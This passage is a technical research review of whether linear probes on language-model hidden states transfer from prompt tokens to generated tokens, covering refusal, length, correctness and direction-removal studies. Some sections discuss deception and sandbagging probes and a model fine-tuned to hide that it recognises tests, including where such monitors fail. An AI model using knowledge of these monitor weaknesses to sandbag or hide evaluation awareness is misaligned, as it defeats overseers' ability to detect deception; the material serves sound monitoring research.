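Sampling limits a forecast more when the model treats each prompt less consistently. If a model refuses half of its prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, a probe that reads these rates perfectly gives only two different scores. A randomly chosen refusal comes from the first half and a randomly chosen answer from the second with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the probe ranks such pairs correctly. With probability 0.18, both come from the same half and tie, which counts as half correct. The best possible AUROC is therefore 0.90. With refusal rates of 70% and 30%, it is only 0.70. The best possible AUROC may well be lower for long outputs, because they have more sampling steps at which the outcome can change.

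There is weak evidence that the probe predicts less accurately when the output is longer. Ashok and May report a correlation of −6.1% between the probe's accuracy and the number of tokens in the output. Lugoloobi and colleagues found a larger effect when they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B on maths problems. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A baseline that used only the prompt's words fell by a similar amount, so some of the decline may come from the label, because the few problems the model still gets wrong may be harder to pick out by any method. A small neural network used in place of the linear probe still scored 0.76 at high effort, which suggests that the linear probe missed some of the information present. On programming problems, the AUROC changed little as effort increased (0.71, 0.67 and 0.69).

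Successful predictions are also about broad properties of a reply, such as whether it is a refusal. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) fitted linear probes to predict the exact token several positions ahead. It found no sign of planning in ordinary text and concluded that planning signals are specific to certain tasks, such as rhyming verse.

A forecast may also miss differences in how a model arrives at its answer. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. They estimated the difficulty of 1,500 problems from the results of 32 models, and followed the hidden states at a fixed layer while each model wrote its solution. Their main measure is

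directness = ‖h_T − h₀‖ / Σ ‖hₜ − hₜ₋₁‖

where h₀ to h_T are the states along the way. It is 1 if the states move in a straight line and close to 0 if they wander and end up near the start. Longer paths are less direct simply because they have more steps, so the researchers subtracted the part of directness that the length of the solution predicts.

On competitive programming problems, the corrected directness rose with difficulty in the reasoning models (median rank correlation 0.41) but not in the chat models (−0.04). Reasoning training did not appear to make difficulty easier for linear probes to predict from the last prompt token. The gap in probe performance between each reasoning model and its chat partner was near zero, and it favoured the reasoning model in some pairs and the chat model in others. Probes can therefore predict difficulty equally well from two models' prompt activations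 even when the models respond to difficulty differently during generation.

### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can succeed on information that the model doesn't use to produce its reply. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the information and see whether the output changes. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, did this with counting, where the right output is easy to define. They showed six open-weight models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, a string of identical items and asked how many there were. A linear regression on the state at the final prompt token recovered the count almost perfectly at every layer tested (R² of 0.94 to 0.999 on held-out counts), as long as the string was short enough for the model to count.

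They then moved the state along the direction that the regression had found:

h′ = h + (c − u·h)u

Here u is that direction scaled to length one, and c is the value for a new target count. After this edit, the regression predicts the target count from h′, and everything orthogonal to u is unchanged. At essentially every layer, the models still gave their original answer. The edits were large enough to matter. In one model, shifting the count by 20 at the last layer moved the state by 57% of the distance between real states with those counts. The only exception was GPT-OSS-120B, whose answers sometimes jumped to one particular wrong number under extreme edits at the last two layers.

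Next, Dai and Fan copied states from a prompt with a different count. Copying the whole final-layer state produced the first token of the other prompt's answer in all 20 trials for each model. Copying everything except the coordinate along u transferred the answer just as well, and copying only that coordinate never transferred it. The coordinate accounts for only 3 to 9% of the squared difference between two such states, so ruling it out hardly narrows down which part of the state carries the answer.

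Edits at other positions had more effect. Shifting the count at every item in the string, starting in the middle layers, moved the answer in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of shift. In those models, the count apparently reaches the answer from the item positions, and the number a probe can read at the final token is a by-product. Counting is a narrow task, and a direction for refusal may behave differently. But the experiment shows that a linear probe's success at a position is not enough to conclude that the model uses the information there.

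Gjølbye and colleagues ran similar tests of difficulty with a direction fitted on generated positions in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They removed linear information about difficulty from stored states until a probe could recover almost none, and the link between difficulty and directness stayed at 0.483. This is weak evidence, because a few directions out of 3,584 usually contribute little to the distances between states. They also added the difficulty direction to the model's states throughout its thinking, at nine strengths, with results no different from adding a random direction. The thinking stayed at 38,000 to 41,000 tokens. A constant shift cancels out of the differences between successive states, so at that layer it could affect directness only by changing what the model wrote next.

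### Why a good forecast is no evidence of transfer

A forecast at the last prompt token estimates the chance of a later event given the prompt alone. In the lock-picking example, a refusal probe at position 13 estimates

P(refusal | x₁, …, x₁₃)

Once the model has written "Start with a tension wrench", a refusal is much less likely, so a useful probe should give a much lower score at position 19. None of the training states included any part of a reply, so the probe was never trained to adjust its score in response to one.

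The same point holds for the weights. Suppose that all differences between the training states lie in a subspace S, and let v be a vector orthogonal to S. Then v·h is the same for every training state h, so the probes w and w + v rank the prompts identically. States in the reply can also differ along v, so the two probes may disagree there. The forecast's accuracy gives no reason to prefer either probe. A difference of means lies in S, so it has no component along v, even if v is the direction that marks refusal in the reply.

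A high AUROC on generated tokens would not show that a probe responds to the reply. If a model refuses half its prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, a probe that repeats its forecast from the last prompt token at every token of the reply would score 0.90, even if it used no information from the reply. A better test is to sample many replies to one prompt and compare the refusals with the answers. The forecast is the same for all of these replies, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5, and only a probe that responds to the reply can score higher. The same applies to safety probes that read only the final prompt token, and to probes for the number of tokens remaining, where the correct value changes at every step.

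The forecasting studies were not designed to test whether a probe transfers from prompt tokens to generated tokens. Lugoloobi and colleagues list the lack of probing during generation as a limitation. Ri and colleagues fitted a new probe at each point of the prompt, and Gjølbye and colleagues did the same at each point of the solution. Fitting separate probes can show that information is available at several positions, but not that the same direction can be used to read it at all of them. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026) tests transfer between datasets, with the probe still reading states from before the answer.

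*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) trained a probe at an extra token added to ask for a true/false judgement, then applied it without retraining at the end of the text, with the extra token left out. The probe stayed well above chance on Gemma 2 2B, but it was near chance on Llama 3.2 3B, and its result on Qwen 2.5 3B was not statistically significant. Neither position was inside a reply that the model was still writing, where the text varies far more.

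## Reading generated tokens with a probe

A probe that makes accurate forecasts from the last prompt token may not work on the reply, so researchers have to test it there. In the lock-picking example, they would fit a probe for refusal at position 13, freeze w and b, and score the tokens from position 14 onwards. They would also fit a second probe on generated tokens and score the same held-out replies with it. If the frozen probe has an AUROC of 0.60 and the second probe 0.90, the states in the reply contain the information, but along a different direction. If both have an AUROC of 0.60, a linear probe can read little at those positions, wherever it was trained.

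Few published studies run this test in full. Most either apply a frozen probe at new positions without fitting a second one there for comparison, or fit a new probe at every position without testing it at the others.

The second probe matters because a frozen probe can fail after a small change in the text. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), frozen probes on networks with random weights were 21–29% accurate on new text with numbered sentences. Removing the numbers, which also shortened the text and shifted the token positions, lowered accuracy to 11–12%. As the paper points out, such a failure does not show that the states lack the information.

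### Moving a frozen probe

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* found mixed results, which are easier to interpret by comparing its frozen probe with newly trained ones. The researchers added the word "True" or "False" after a model's answer to a trivia question and trained a probe on that word to predict whether it was right about the answer. They then applied this frozen probe to the last token of the answer, where they also trained new probes to predict whether the answer was correct. The table gives AUROCs for the strongest type of probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers.

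| Model | Trained and tested at the added word | Same probe at the end of the answer | Probe trained at the end of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | Not significant | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.73 | Not significant | 0.62 |

On Llama, the end of the answer contained plenty of information about correctness, but the frozen probe did not detect it. On Gemma, the frozen probe did almost as well as a probe trained at the end of the answer. Linear probes lost more when moved. The best linear method at Gemma's added word scored 0.71 there and 0.59 at the end of the answer. Logistic regression still scored 0.64 after the move, while the difference of means was no longer significant.

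The move also changed what the probe had to predict. After the word "False", a high score means the answer is wrong. The researchers balanced the training set so that correctness alone did not predict the label, so training never rewarded the probe for scoring correct answers higher. The failures on Llama and Qwen may therefore come from the change in label as much as from the change in position.

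In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) trained detectors on 7,000 conversations that GPT-5.6 Luna had written and that Gemma 3 1B and 4B only read. They then ran the frozen detectors on text the Gemma models were writing themselves. The detectors assign each token one of seven topics, such as legal or healthcare. They are small neural networks rather than linear probes, and they also take earlier tokens into account. Most of them use features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of many features, with only a few active at once.

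Mallagundla and Patel then had Gemma reply to 1,000 held-out prompts. With the better methods of choosing features, the detectors assigned 90 to 98% of the generated tokens a topic that the prompt had asked for. The conversations covered 2.65 topics on average, so random labels would match a requested topic about 38% of the time. When they deleted a topic from a finished reply but left it in the prompt, the detectors assigned that topic to only 1 to 4% of the tokens on average, so the labels did not simply reflect the topics in the prompt.

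This is good evidence that a detector can transfer from another model's text to the model's own. It is much weaker evidence about transfer from the prompt, because about 94% of the labelled training tokens were in replies. The generated text also had no token-by-token labels, and no detector was trained on Gemma's replies for comparison.

One set of detectors used the features with the largest total activation, whether or not those features distinguished the topics. These detectors did poorly, but a test on GPT's text largely hid the problem. On that text, one such detector for Gemma 3 4B had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) only 5 points below that of a detector with better features. The gap was larger on Gemma's own replies, where the share of tokens it labeled with a requested topic was 25 points lower than the better detector's.

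Frozen probes did worse at detecting whether a model had recognised that it was being tested. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign "§" in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They tried ten linear probes at 11 points in the input, reasoning and output, always before the sign appeared. Four of the probes came from pairs of prompts that suggested either an evaluation or real use. None of the ten reliably predicted the sign. Donnelly and colleagues had fitted all ten to the original model, so the fine-tuning, rather than the token positions, may have caused the failure. The model's internal states may also differ between a prompt that mentions a test and a question that only looks like part of one.

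### Fitting probes throughout the reply

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, studied the number of tokens left in a reply, which changes with every generated token. They trained one linear probe at the last prompt token to predict the total length, and another across all generated tokens to predict the remaining length. To compare the two, they turned the first prediction into a countdown by subtracting one for each token the model wrote. The countdown uses no hidden states from the reply, so the second probe can beat it only by reading information that was not captured in the first prediction.

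The table gives the average error in tokens for Llama 3.1 8B. The constant guess is the median remaining length in the dataset.

| Dataset | Constant guess | Countdown from the prompt | Probe at every generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |
| Multiple choice with reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
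| Counting up to a given number | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |

The probe at generated tokens beat the constant guess in all 20 cases, which covered three models and seven datasets with one combination missing. It beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 cases, lost to it by more than one token in five, and was within a token of it in the other two. The countdown is hard to beat at counting, where the prompt fixes the length of the reply. For most other tasks, the states in the reply contain newer information about how many tokens are left.

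Some of that information could not have been in the prompt state, because sampling had not yet determined the length. When Merzouk and colleagues drew ten replies to each GSM8K question, a reply's length differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. The prompt probe's initial prediction had an error of 42.3 tokens, which is not much larger.

The study did not apply the frozen prompt probe to generated states, so the comparison does not test transfer from prompt tokens to generated tokens. It did test whether the probe trained on generated tokens transfers between datasets. That probe beat the constant guess for the new dataset in 29 of 44 tests when trained on ordinary questions, but in only 2 of 28 when trained on counting tasks. A frozen probe can therefore fail on generated text even when it was trained only on states from generated text.

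The probe's estimate of how many tokens remain can also rise during generation. In Qwen3-4B's solutions to GSM8K problems, it rose by an average of 72.8 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", a word that often introduces a correction. At comparable positions without the word, it fell by 0.7. The probe may have detected that the model now had more work to do, or it may only have learned that "Wait" tends to come long before the end. The controls did not distinguish between these explanations. All 55 occurrences were in solutions where the probe's estimates were among the least accurate. In one of them, the estimate rose from 71 to 277 when about 800 tokens remained.

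Merzouk and colleagues also steered with the probe's direction. Adding it at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B changed the average length of a GSM8K solution from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283, depending on the sign and strength. The effect was erratic at the two earlier layers they tried. They did not compare the probe's direction with a random one, so the effect may not be specific to the probe's direction.

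Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, tracked a different property through a reply: whether the reasoning will lead to a correct answer. They trained a very small model (3 million parameters) on an arithmetic game called ChainSearch. The model is given six numbers, such as 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and has to combine them to reach a target, such as 425. If it multiplies 6 by 75, it can no longer reach the target, so it has to write "BACK" and try something else, such as 10 × 50 − 75. A program can check at every step whether the target is still reachable.

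They fitted separate probes at different kinds of token, such as operators and results. The AUROC for predicting a correct final answer was already above chance early in the reply, dipped slightly, and then rose to about 0.94 at the end. The curve looked much the same when they excluded replies with more than eight BACKs. Part of the rise is unsurprising, since by the end the text itself shows whether the search reached the target. Adding the probes' directions to the model's states did not reliably improve its answers. When they steered all 22 selected attention heads, for example, 3 of 256 answers changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong.

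Later positions were also more informative in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), which tested probes for a model's uncertainty about the code it writes. In a test of transfer between token positions, probes performed better towards the end of the response, approaching the performance of the best probes for a single fixed position. This is evidence that a probe can transfer within a response, which is a smaller change than moving from the prompt to the response.

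### Why the angle between two directions is not enough

Nwadike and colleagues compared the directions found at different positions by averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of positions. They did not score the states at one position with a probe from another. Differences of means were more similar across positions than the weights of fitted probes were. Directions were most similar in the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. A high average suggests that a frozen probe would transfer, but neither a high nor a low average is conclusive.

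The reason is that a probe's accuracy also depends on how the states vary. If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ(w·Δ / √(2wᵀΣw))

where Δ is the difference between the two group means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the states vary within each group. The numerator is the gap along the probe, and wᵀΣw is the variance of the scores.

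A low cosine similarity between a probe fitted on the prompt and one fitted on the reply doesn't show that the first would fail on the reply. Suppose that refused and answered requests differ in the reply by two standard deviations along each of two perpendicular directions. A probe along either direction has an AUROC of 0.92, although the cosine similarity between them is 0. This could easily happen, because a refusal may show in both an apologetic tone and the absence of instructions.

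Two probes with a high cosine similarity can also perform very differently. Suppose the groups differ by 2 along one direction, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 along that direction and 10 along a perpendicular one. A probe along the first direction again has an AUROC of 0.92. A second probe that has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the first but leans towards the noisy direction has an AUROC of only 0.66.

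Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured both the angle and the loss of accuracy when moving probes between models. Tsatsos trained probes to separate safe from unsafe requests in four base models, which had no chat training, using the average state over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Tsatsos then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on text from DeepSeek-R1. The token positions stayed the same, so this is not a test of transfer from prompt to reply.

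The requests came from XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" In the successors, the difference of means between unsafe and safe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC of the frozen probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC.

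Rotations of this size do limited damage. In the earlier toy example, where the noise is equal in all directions, rotating the gap by 35 degrees leaves 82% of it along the probe and lowers the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.88. Based on the angles alone, the frozen probes should have kept 82 to 86% of the separation between the groups in the reasoning models, but they kept 88 to 98%. This may be partly because the angle is measured between two differences of means, while the probe is a logistic regression whose weights can point in another direction. The probes also partly detected how harmful a request sounds, which may survive retraining more easily than a finer judgement.

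Other comparisons suggest that the angle is a useful hint in some settings. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tested preference probes from one layer of a model on its other layers. Probes from the later layers had similar directions and predicted well at each other's layers, while transfer between early and late layers was poor. For transfer between models, however, Alpman's *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) concluded that better alignment does not mean better probe transfer.

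Transfer between models can depend on the token position. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes between base models and their post-trained versions and measured the loss in d′, the gap between the groups in standard deviations. On the tokens of a text the models were reading, the average loss was at most 0.15 at any depth. In the toy example, where d′ is 2, a loss of 0.15 would lower the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.90. At the position where the model forms its answer, post-training had reorganised the information. In four of six model families, even probes trained and tested on the post-trained version were less accurate there than probes trained and tested on the base version, on at least one set of texts. An auditor who finds that a probe still works on prompt tokens after a model update should therefore test it again where the model begins its reply.

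### Combining the scores of many tokens

A reply usually has one label but many hidden states, so a monitor needs a rule for turning many scores into one. It can use the score at the last token, the mean over all tokens or the maximum. For a linear probe, averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average state:

(1/n) Σ (w·hₜ + b) = w·h̄ + b

where h̄ is the average of the n states. The maximum has no such shortcut, because the monitor has to score each token first.

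The best rule for combining token scores depends on how the evidence is spread over the reply. Suppose a reply has 100 tokens whose scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and a false statement raises the score of one token by 5. The mean rises by only 0.05, so it separates false from true replies with an AUROC of 0.64, while the maximum has an AUROC of about 0.99. If the false statement instead raises every token's score by 0.3, the AUROC is 0.98 for the mean and only about 0.7 for the maximum. The maximum also grows with length. In a reply with no false statement, it averages 2.5 for 100 tokens and 3.2 for 1,000, so a threshold chosen on short replies would raise more false alarms on long ones.

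Probing only the last token avoids the need to combine scores, but that token's state may not contain all the relevant information. In a controlled experiment in *Speculative Probing* (2026), probes on the last token performed worse than classifiers that use the whole sequence. The choice of token within an answer also matters. In 2024, Orgad and colleagues fitted separate probes at several positions and got the best results at the last token of the exact answer, according to a discussion under the forum post *Try training token-level probes*.

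That post compares several ways of labelling tokens. Its author had Claude write about 500 questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer, such as "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is Paris" and the same sentence ending in "London". The author then trained probes on the states of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model as it read these answers. A probe on the average state and one on the last token did similarly well, but a probe trained by giving every token the label of the whole answer did badly.

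Causal attention explains the bad result. The two sentences about France are identical up to the word "is", so their hidden states are identical up to that point too. This method labels one set true and the other false, but no probe can learn to separate identical states. The labels are only informative from the first word that differs.

For about 100 of the questions, the author had a second Claude model mark the tokens that made the answer wrong, and trained a probe on those labels. This probe mostly gave high scores to the wrong words and low scores to the rest, although it struggled with names that span several tokens. It classified whole answers better than the averaging probe did, despite having fewer examples, but the two were tested on different sets. In a quick check on statements in another format, it worked only partly. Because Qwen had not written any of the answers, the probe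 could at best detect false words, not an intention to lie.

A token's label can also depend on what happens later in the reply. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) compared 26 ways of training probes to raise an alarm before a reply breaks down. The selected method trained on a 512-token window around the start of the failure and labeled every token as positive from 256 tokens before that start onward. A probe trained this way partly predicts a later failure, but it does so from tokens within the reply.

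Two forum experiments from 2026 show how much the choice of tokens can affect a result. They used three sets of honest and deceptive responses that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had collected for a study of deception probes. In one set the model plays a role, in another it trades on inside information, and in the third it may deliberately give wrong answers on a test (sandbagging). The experimenter trained probes on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using each model's state averaged over the whole response.

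On held-out responses from the same set, the probes' average AUROC for each model was between 0.88 and 0.91. On responses from a different set, the average over 30 tests was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. The probes trained on role-playing scored 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging, so they usually ranked deceptive responses below honest ones. Reversing their sign would have raised these scores to between 0.73 and 0.84, but an operator would need labelled sandbagging examples to know the sign was wrong.

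The follow-up tested whether averaging over the whole response had caused the reversal. Role-playing responses are free dialogue, while sandbagging responses contain structured reasoning and a multiple-choice answer. The experimenter replaced each of 912 sandbagging responses with a fixed sentence stating the same answer and scored both versions with Llama 3.2 3B. The experimenter trained a separate role-playing probe for each way of averaging.

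| Tokens averaged | AUROC on the original responses | AUROC on the fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The same replacement raised the AUROC under one rule and lowered it under the other. The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. Removing the formatting tags had not helped in earlier trials, so the tags alone probably do not explain the reversal. The fixed sentence also removed the reasoning that had made a response deceptive, although the response kept its label, and it always put the answer near the end. The experiment does not show which of these changes mattered. The probes were also trained on different averages, so the cause could be in the training as well as the scoring.

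Llama 3.3 70B wrote the responses, and the smaller models tested only read them, so a label of "deceptive" describes what the larger model did. The low scores are evidence that these probes transfer badly between kinds of text, but they don't measure how well a probe would detect deception in a small model's own replies.

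## Removing directions found on the prompt during generation

Removing a direction while the model writes is a harder test than reading it with a probe, because the output changes only if the states in the reply have a component along that direction and later layers depend on it. In *DecodeShare*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues estimated one set of directions at the last prompt token and another on generated tokens, then removed each set while the model answered questions and compared the loss of accuracy. In the main experiment, accuracy fell only when they removed the directions from generated tokens. In some appendix runs, removing either set reduced accuracy by a similar amount. The design also leaves open whether the main result comes from generation itself or from the greater variety of tokens in a reply.

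### Finding directions that many tasks share

Shao and colleagues looked for directions that a model uses in many tasks, rather than a direction that represents one concept. They took 128 prompts from each of eight question-answering and maths datasets and had the model reply, always choosing the top-scoring token. They recorded the hidden state at one layer for every generated token. They then subtracted each task's average state from that task's states and pooled an equal number of states from every task.

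Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions in such a pool, ordered by how much the states vary along them. The researchers kept enough directions to cover 95% of the variance. At layer 10 of Llama 2 7B Chat, this took 2,989 of the 4,096 possible directions. For each task t and direction i, they calculated

r(t, i) = (variance of task t along direction i) / (variance of task t along all kept directions)

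A direction counts as shared if r(t, i) is at least 0.001 in every task. This threshold is three times the share each direction would have (about 0.00033) if a task's variance were spread evenly across all 2,989 directions. In Llama 2, 109 directions met this threshold, but almost none did when the researchers scrambled the data to destroy any sharing between tasks.

The number of shared directions depended heavily on the threshold. One direction passed at 0.01, and more than 2,300 passed at 0.0001. In a broader collection of 13 datasets, no direction in Llama 2 passed in all 13, but 35 passed in at least eight.

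### What happens when they are removed

The researchers put the shared directions in the columns of Q and replace h with h − QQᵀh at each decode step, leaving the prompt states unchanged. Their main measure is accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They supply each candidate answer in turn, add up the log probabilities the model gives to its tokens, and take the candidate with the highest total as the model's choice. This is teacher forcing over a very short reply, and it prevents a correct answer from being marked wrong because of an unexpected format.

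Removing directions along which the states vary a lot might do harm simply because it removes a large part of each state. Shao and colleagues therefore ran two controls that removed other directions but matched the average squared length of the removed part, which they call its energy. One control removed the same number of directions but scaled up the subtraction. The other removed many more directions at normal strength. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options, removing the shared directions lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 51.7% to 21.7%. Accuracy was 47.8% under the scaled control and 54.0% under the other, which removed 1,843 directions. The damage therefore depends on which directions are removed, not only on how much energy is removed.

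The directions also matter for tasks that were not used to find them. When the researchers estimated the subspace without a dataset and then removed it while testing on that dataset, average accuracy over eight datasets fell from 40.1% to 33.9%, while removing random directions left it at 40.3%. When the model had to write out its answers, accuracy fell from 27.4% to 15.1%. The share of those replies that ended normally also dropped from 91% to 45%, and their average length rose from 92.5 to 144 tokens. On GSM8K, removing the subspace in only the first, middle or last third of the reply lowered accuracy from 25% to 14.1%, 6.2% and 12.5% respectively, so the model depends on it throughout the reply.

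In a further experiment, the researchers took 449 questions that Llama 2 answered correctly until they removed the subspace at layer 10. Putting the missing component back at only the first decode step restored 85.7% of the correct answers, compared with 5.3% for a random subspace of the same size. In Qwen2.5 7B, the random subspace restored 49.8%, so the effect is less specific to the removed subspace in that model. On a set of algebra problems, a component taken from a different question restored 78.7% of Llama 2's lost answers, slightly more than the 75.1% restored by the question's own component.

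If another question's component works equally well, the component can't contain the answer. It seems to have a fairly constant value that later layers depend on, so setting it to zero disrupts them. Replacing the component with its average instead of zero would show how much of the damage comes from losing that constant part and how much from losing information about the question.

### Swapping in directions from the prompt

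To test transfer, Shao and colleagues repeated the procedure with states from the last prompt token. In Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 10, 48 directions from the last prompt token passed the threshold, compared with 136 from generated tokens, so they used 48 of each. They removed the decode basis (from generated tokens), the prompt basis or a random basis, either during decoding or during prefill. The table shows accuracy in percent for removal during decoding, on five of the seven datasets and on average over all seven. The guessing column is calculated from the number of options per question.

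| Dataset | Guessing | No removal | Decode basis | Prompt basis | Random basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 53.3 | 23.1 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| QASC (science) | 12.5 | 48.9 | 13.7 | 50.3 | 49.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | about 25 | 51.5 | 26.5 | 50.9 | 51.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50 | 69.1 | 52.7 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no) | 50 | 49.6 | 52.8 | 49.6 | 49.6 |
| Mean of seven | about 30 | 50.8 | 31.3 | 51.0 | 51.1 |

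Removing the decode basis lowered mean accuracy by 19.5 percentage points, while removing the prompt basis raised it by 0.2, about the same effect as removing random directions. The 19.5-point drop understates the damage, because removing the decode basis left accuracy near chance on every dataset. On StrategyQA, the model was already guessing, and its rise to 52.8% may only mean that it settled on the more common answer. Removing any of the bases during prefill changed mean accuracy by less than one point.

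The contrast also appeared in larger and smaller models, on four of the datasets. Removing the decode basis lowered accuracy by 22.9 points in Llama 3.2 3B, 32.0 in Llama 2 13B and 34.8 in Llama 2 70B. Removing the prompt basis lowered it by 5.0 points in the smallest model and changed it by about one point or less in the other two. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because another set of runs on the same models, layers and datasets gave losses of 21.9, 9.6 and 20.3 points from removing the decode basis.

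Both bases had 48 directions, but that doesn't mean removing them took away equal amounts of the generated states. Generated states vary substantially along the decode directions in every task, but may have only a small component along the prompt directions. The energy controls compared the decode basis with other directions, not with the prompt basis. A test that matched the energy of the two bases would show whether the prompt directions are irrelevant to the answer or the generated states just have a small component along them.

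### Runs in which the prompt basis did equal damage

*DecodeShare* states on its slides that "prefill directions do not transfer to decode-time decisions", but several results in the paper's appendix don't fit that statement. They come from the same kind of experiment, where directions are removed only during decoding, but it removes 16, 126 or 129 directions instead of 48. The table gives the change in mean accuracy, in percentage points.

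| Test | Directions | Decode basis | Prompt basis | Random basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, seven datasets, supplied answers | 48 | −19.5 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Eight datasets, supplied answers | 16 | −12.6 | −12.1 | about 0 |
| Eight datasets, supplied answers | 126 | −19.0 | −18.2 | +0.1 |
| Eight datasets, written answers | 129 | −18.0 | −4.3 | +0.4 |

With 126 directions and supplied answers, removing the prompt basis did almost as much damage overall as removing the decode basis. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell from 55.6% to 20.4% with the prompt basis removed and to 23.8% with the decode basis removed. On ARC-Challenge, it fell from 53.1% to 23.0% and 27.9%, respectively. The decode basis did clearly more damage on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Accuracy there fell from 68.0% to 62.6% with the prompt basis removed and to 50.8% with the decode basis removed.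 The 16-direction runs show the same pattern, so the number of directions alone doesn't explain why removing the prompt basis was harmless in the main test.

Shao and colleagues describe these runs as a replication of their main result, but the figures for supplied answers contradict it. The baseline accuracies also differ from those in the main test (CommonsenseQA starts at 55.6% here and 53.3% there), so something else in the set-up must have changed, perhaps the text before each candidate answer. Until someone identifies the difference, the main table is evidence that a prompt basis can fail completely, but not that it usually does.

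The results for written answers are more consistent. In the same batch of runs as the 126-direction test, removing the decode basis reduced the model's accuracy on written GSM8K solutions from 19.6% to 0.3%, while removing the prompt basis reduced it only to 19.1%. With 129 directions, removing the prompt basis reduced accuracy from 49.6% to 39.1% on ARC-Challenge and from 43.8% to 41.4% on StrategyQA. Removing the decode basis reduced StrategyQA accuracy to 10.5%, which is far below guessing for yes/no questions, so many replies probably contained no usable answer. One possible explanation for the whole pattern, which the experiments did not test, is that the last prompt token shares directions with the first tokens of a short answer but few with a long chain of reasoning.

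### Generation or variety of tokens?

A transformer computes the same states in prefill and decode, so the difference between the two bases must come from the tokens the researchers used to estimate them. They estimated the prompt basis from the state at the last position of each prompt, which gave 1,024 states across eight tasks with 128 prompts each. They estimated the decode basis from every step of every reply, which gave at least 18,560 states at layer 10 of Llama 2. The last prompt token is also much the same each time, whereas a reply contains digits, line breaks, names and ordinary words.

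Differences in the variety of tokens sampled could alone produce much of the difference. Suppose a researcher takes 1,000 states at full stops and another 1,000 at random words on the same page. The second sample varies along directions that distinguish nouns from verbs and digits from letters. The first sample hardly varies along those directions, because every token is a full stop. Removing the directions found at random words would then disrupt the model's processing of any ordinary text, including text it is only reading.

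One comparison in the appendix separates the effect of phase (prompt or generation) from the effect of the number of states, at least for the size of the pooled subspace. Shao and colleagues needed 456 directions to cover 95% of the variance in Llama 2 at the last prompt token, 644 at a single fixed decode step and 2,961 across all decode steps together. The count thus rose by 188 from the prompt to one decode step, and by another 2,317 from one step to all of them. A sample of 1,024 states cannot vary along more than 1,024 directions, so part of the second increase would have occurred with any larger sample. They did not test how much damage removing the single-step basis does, although it would have been a much closer match for the prompt basis.

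The content of the decode basis also points to variety. At layer 28, its directions were more closely aligned with the model's output vectors for line breaks (0.374) and digits (0.314) than the prompt directions were (0.190 and 0.159). Alignment with sentiment words hardly differed (0.171 and 0.182). At layer 10, a probe restricted to 29 of 32 shared directions detected digits with an average precision of 0.966, where 1 is perfect. Removing those 29 directions lowered accuracy by 16.8 points, slightly more than removing all 32. But questions also contain digits and line breaks, so a basis from the middle of the prompt might include many of the same directions.

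The large angles between the prompt and decode bases are not conclusive evidence of a mismatch between the two phases. When the most similar directions in the two bases were paired, the angles between them averaged 79.7 degrees, somewhat less than the roughly 85 degrees expected for two random 48-dimensional subspaces. But two bases from generated text can also be far apart. When Shao and colleagues estimated the decode basis on sampled text instead of text made from top-scoring tokens, it differed from the original by an average of 57 to 71 degrees at the same layer, depending on the temperature. As with probes, testing transfer requires applying one basis to the other's text, and the researchers did not try removing a basis estimated with one decoding method while the model used the other.

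Three further removal tests would separate the explanations:

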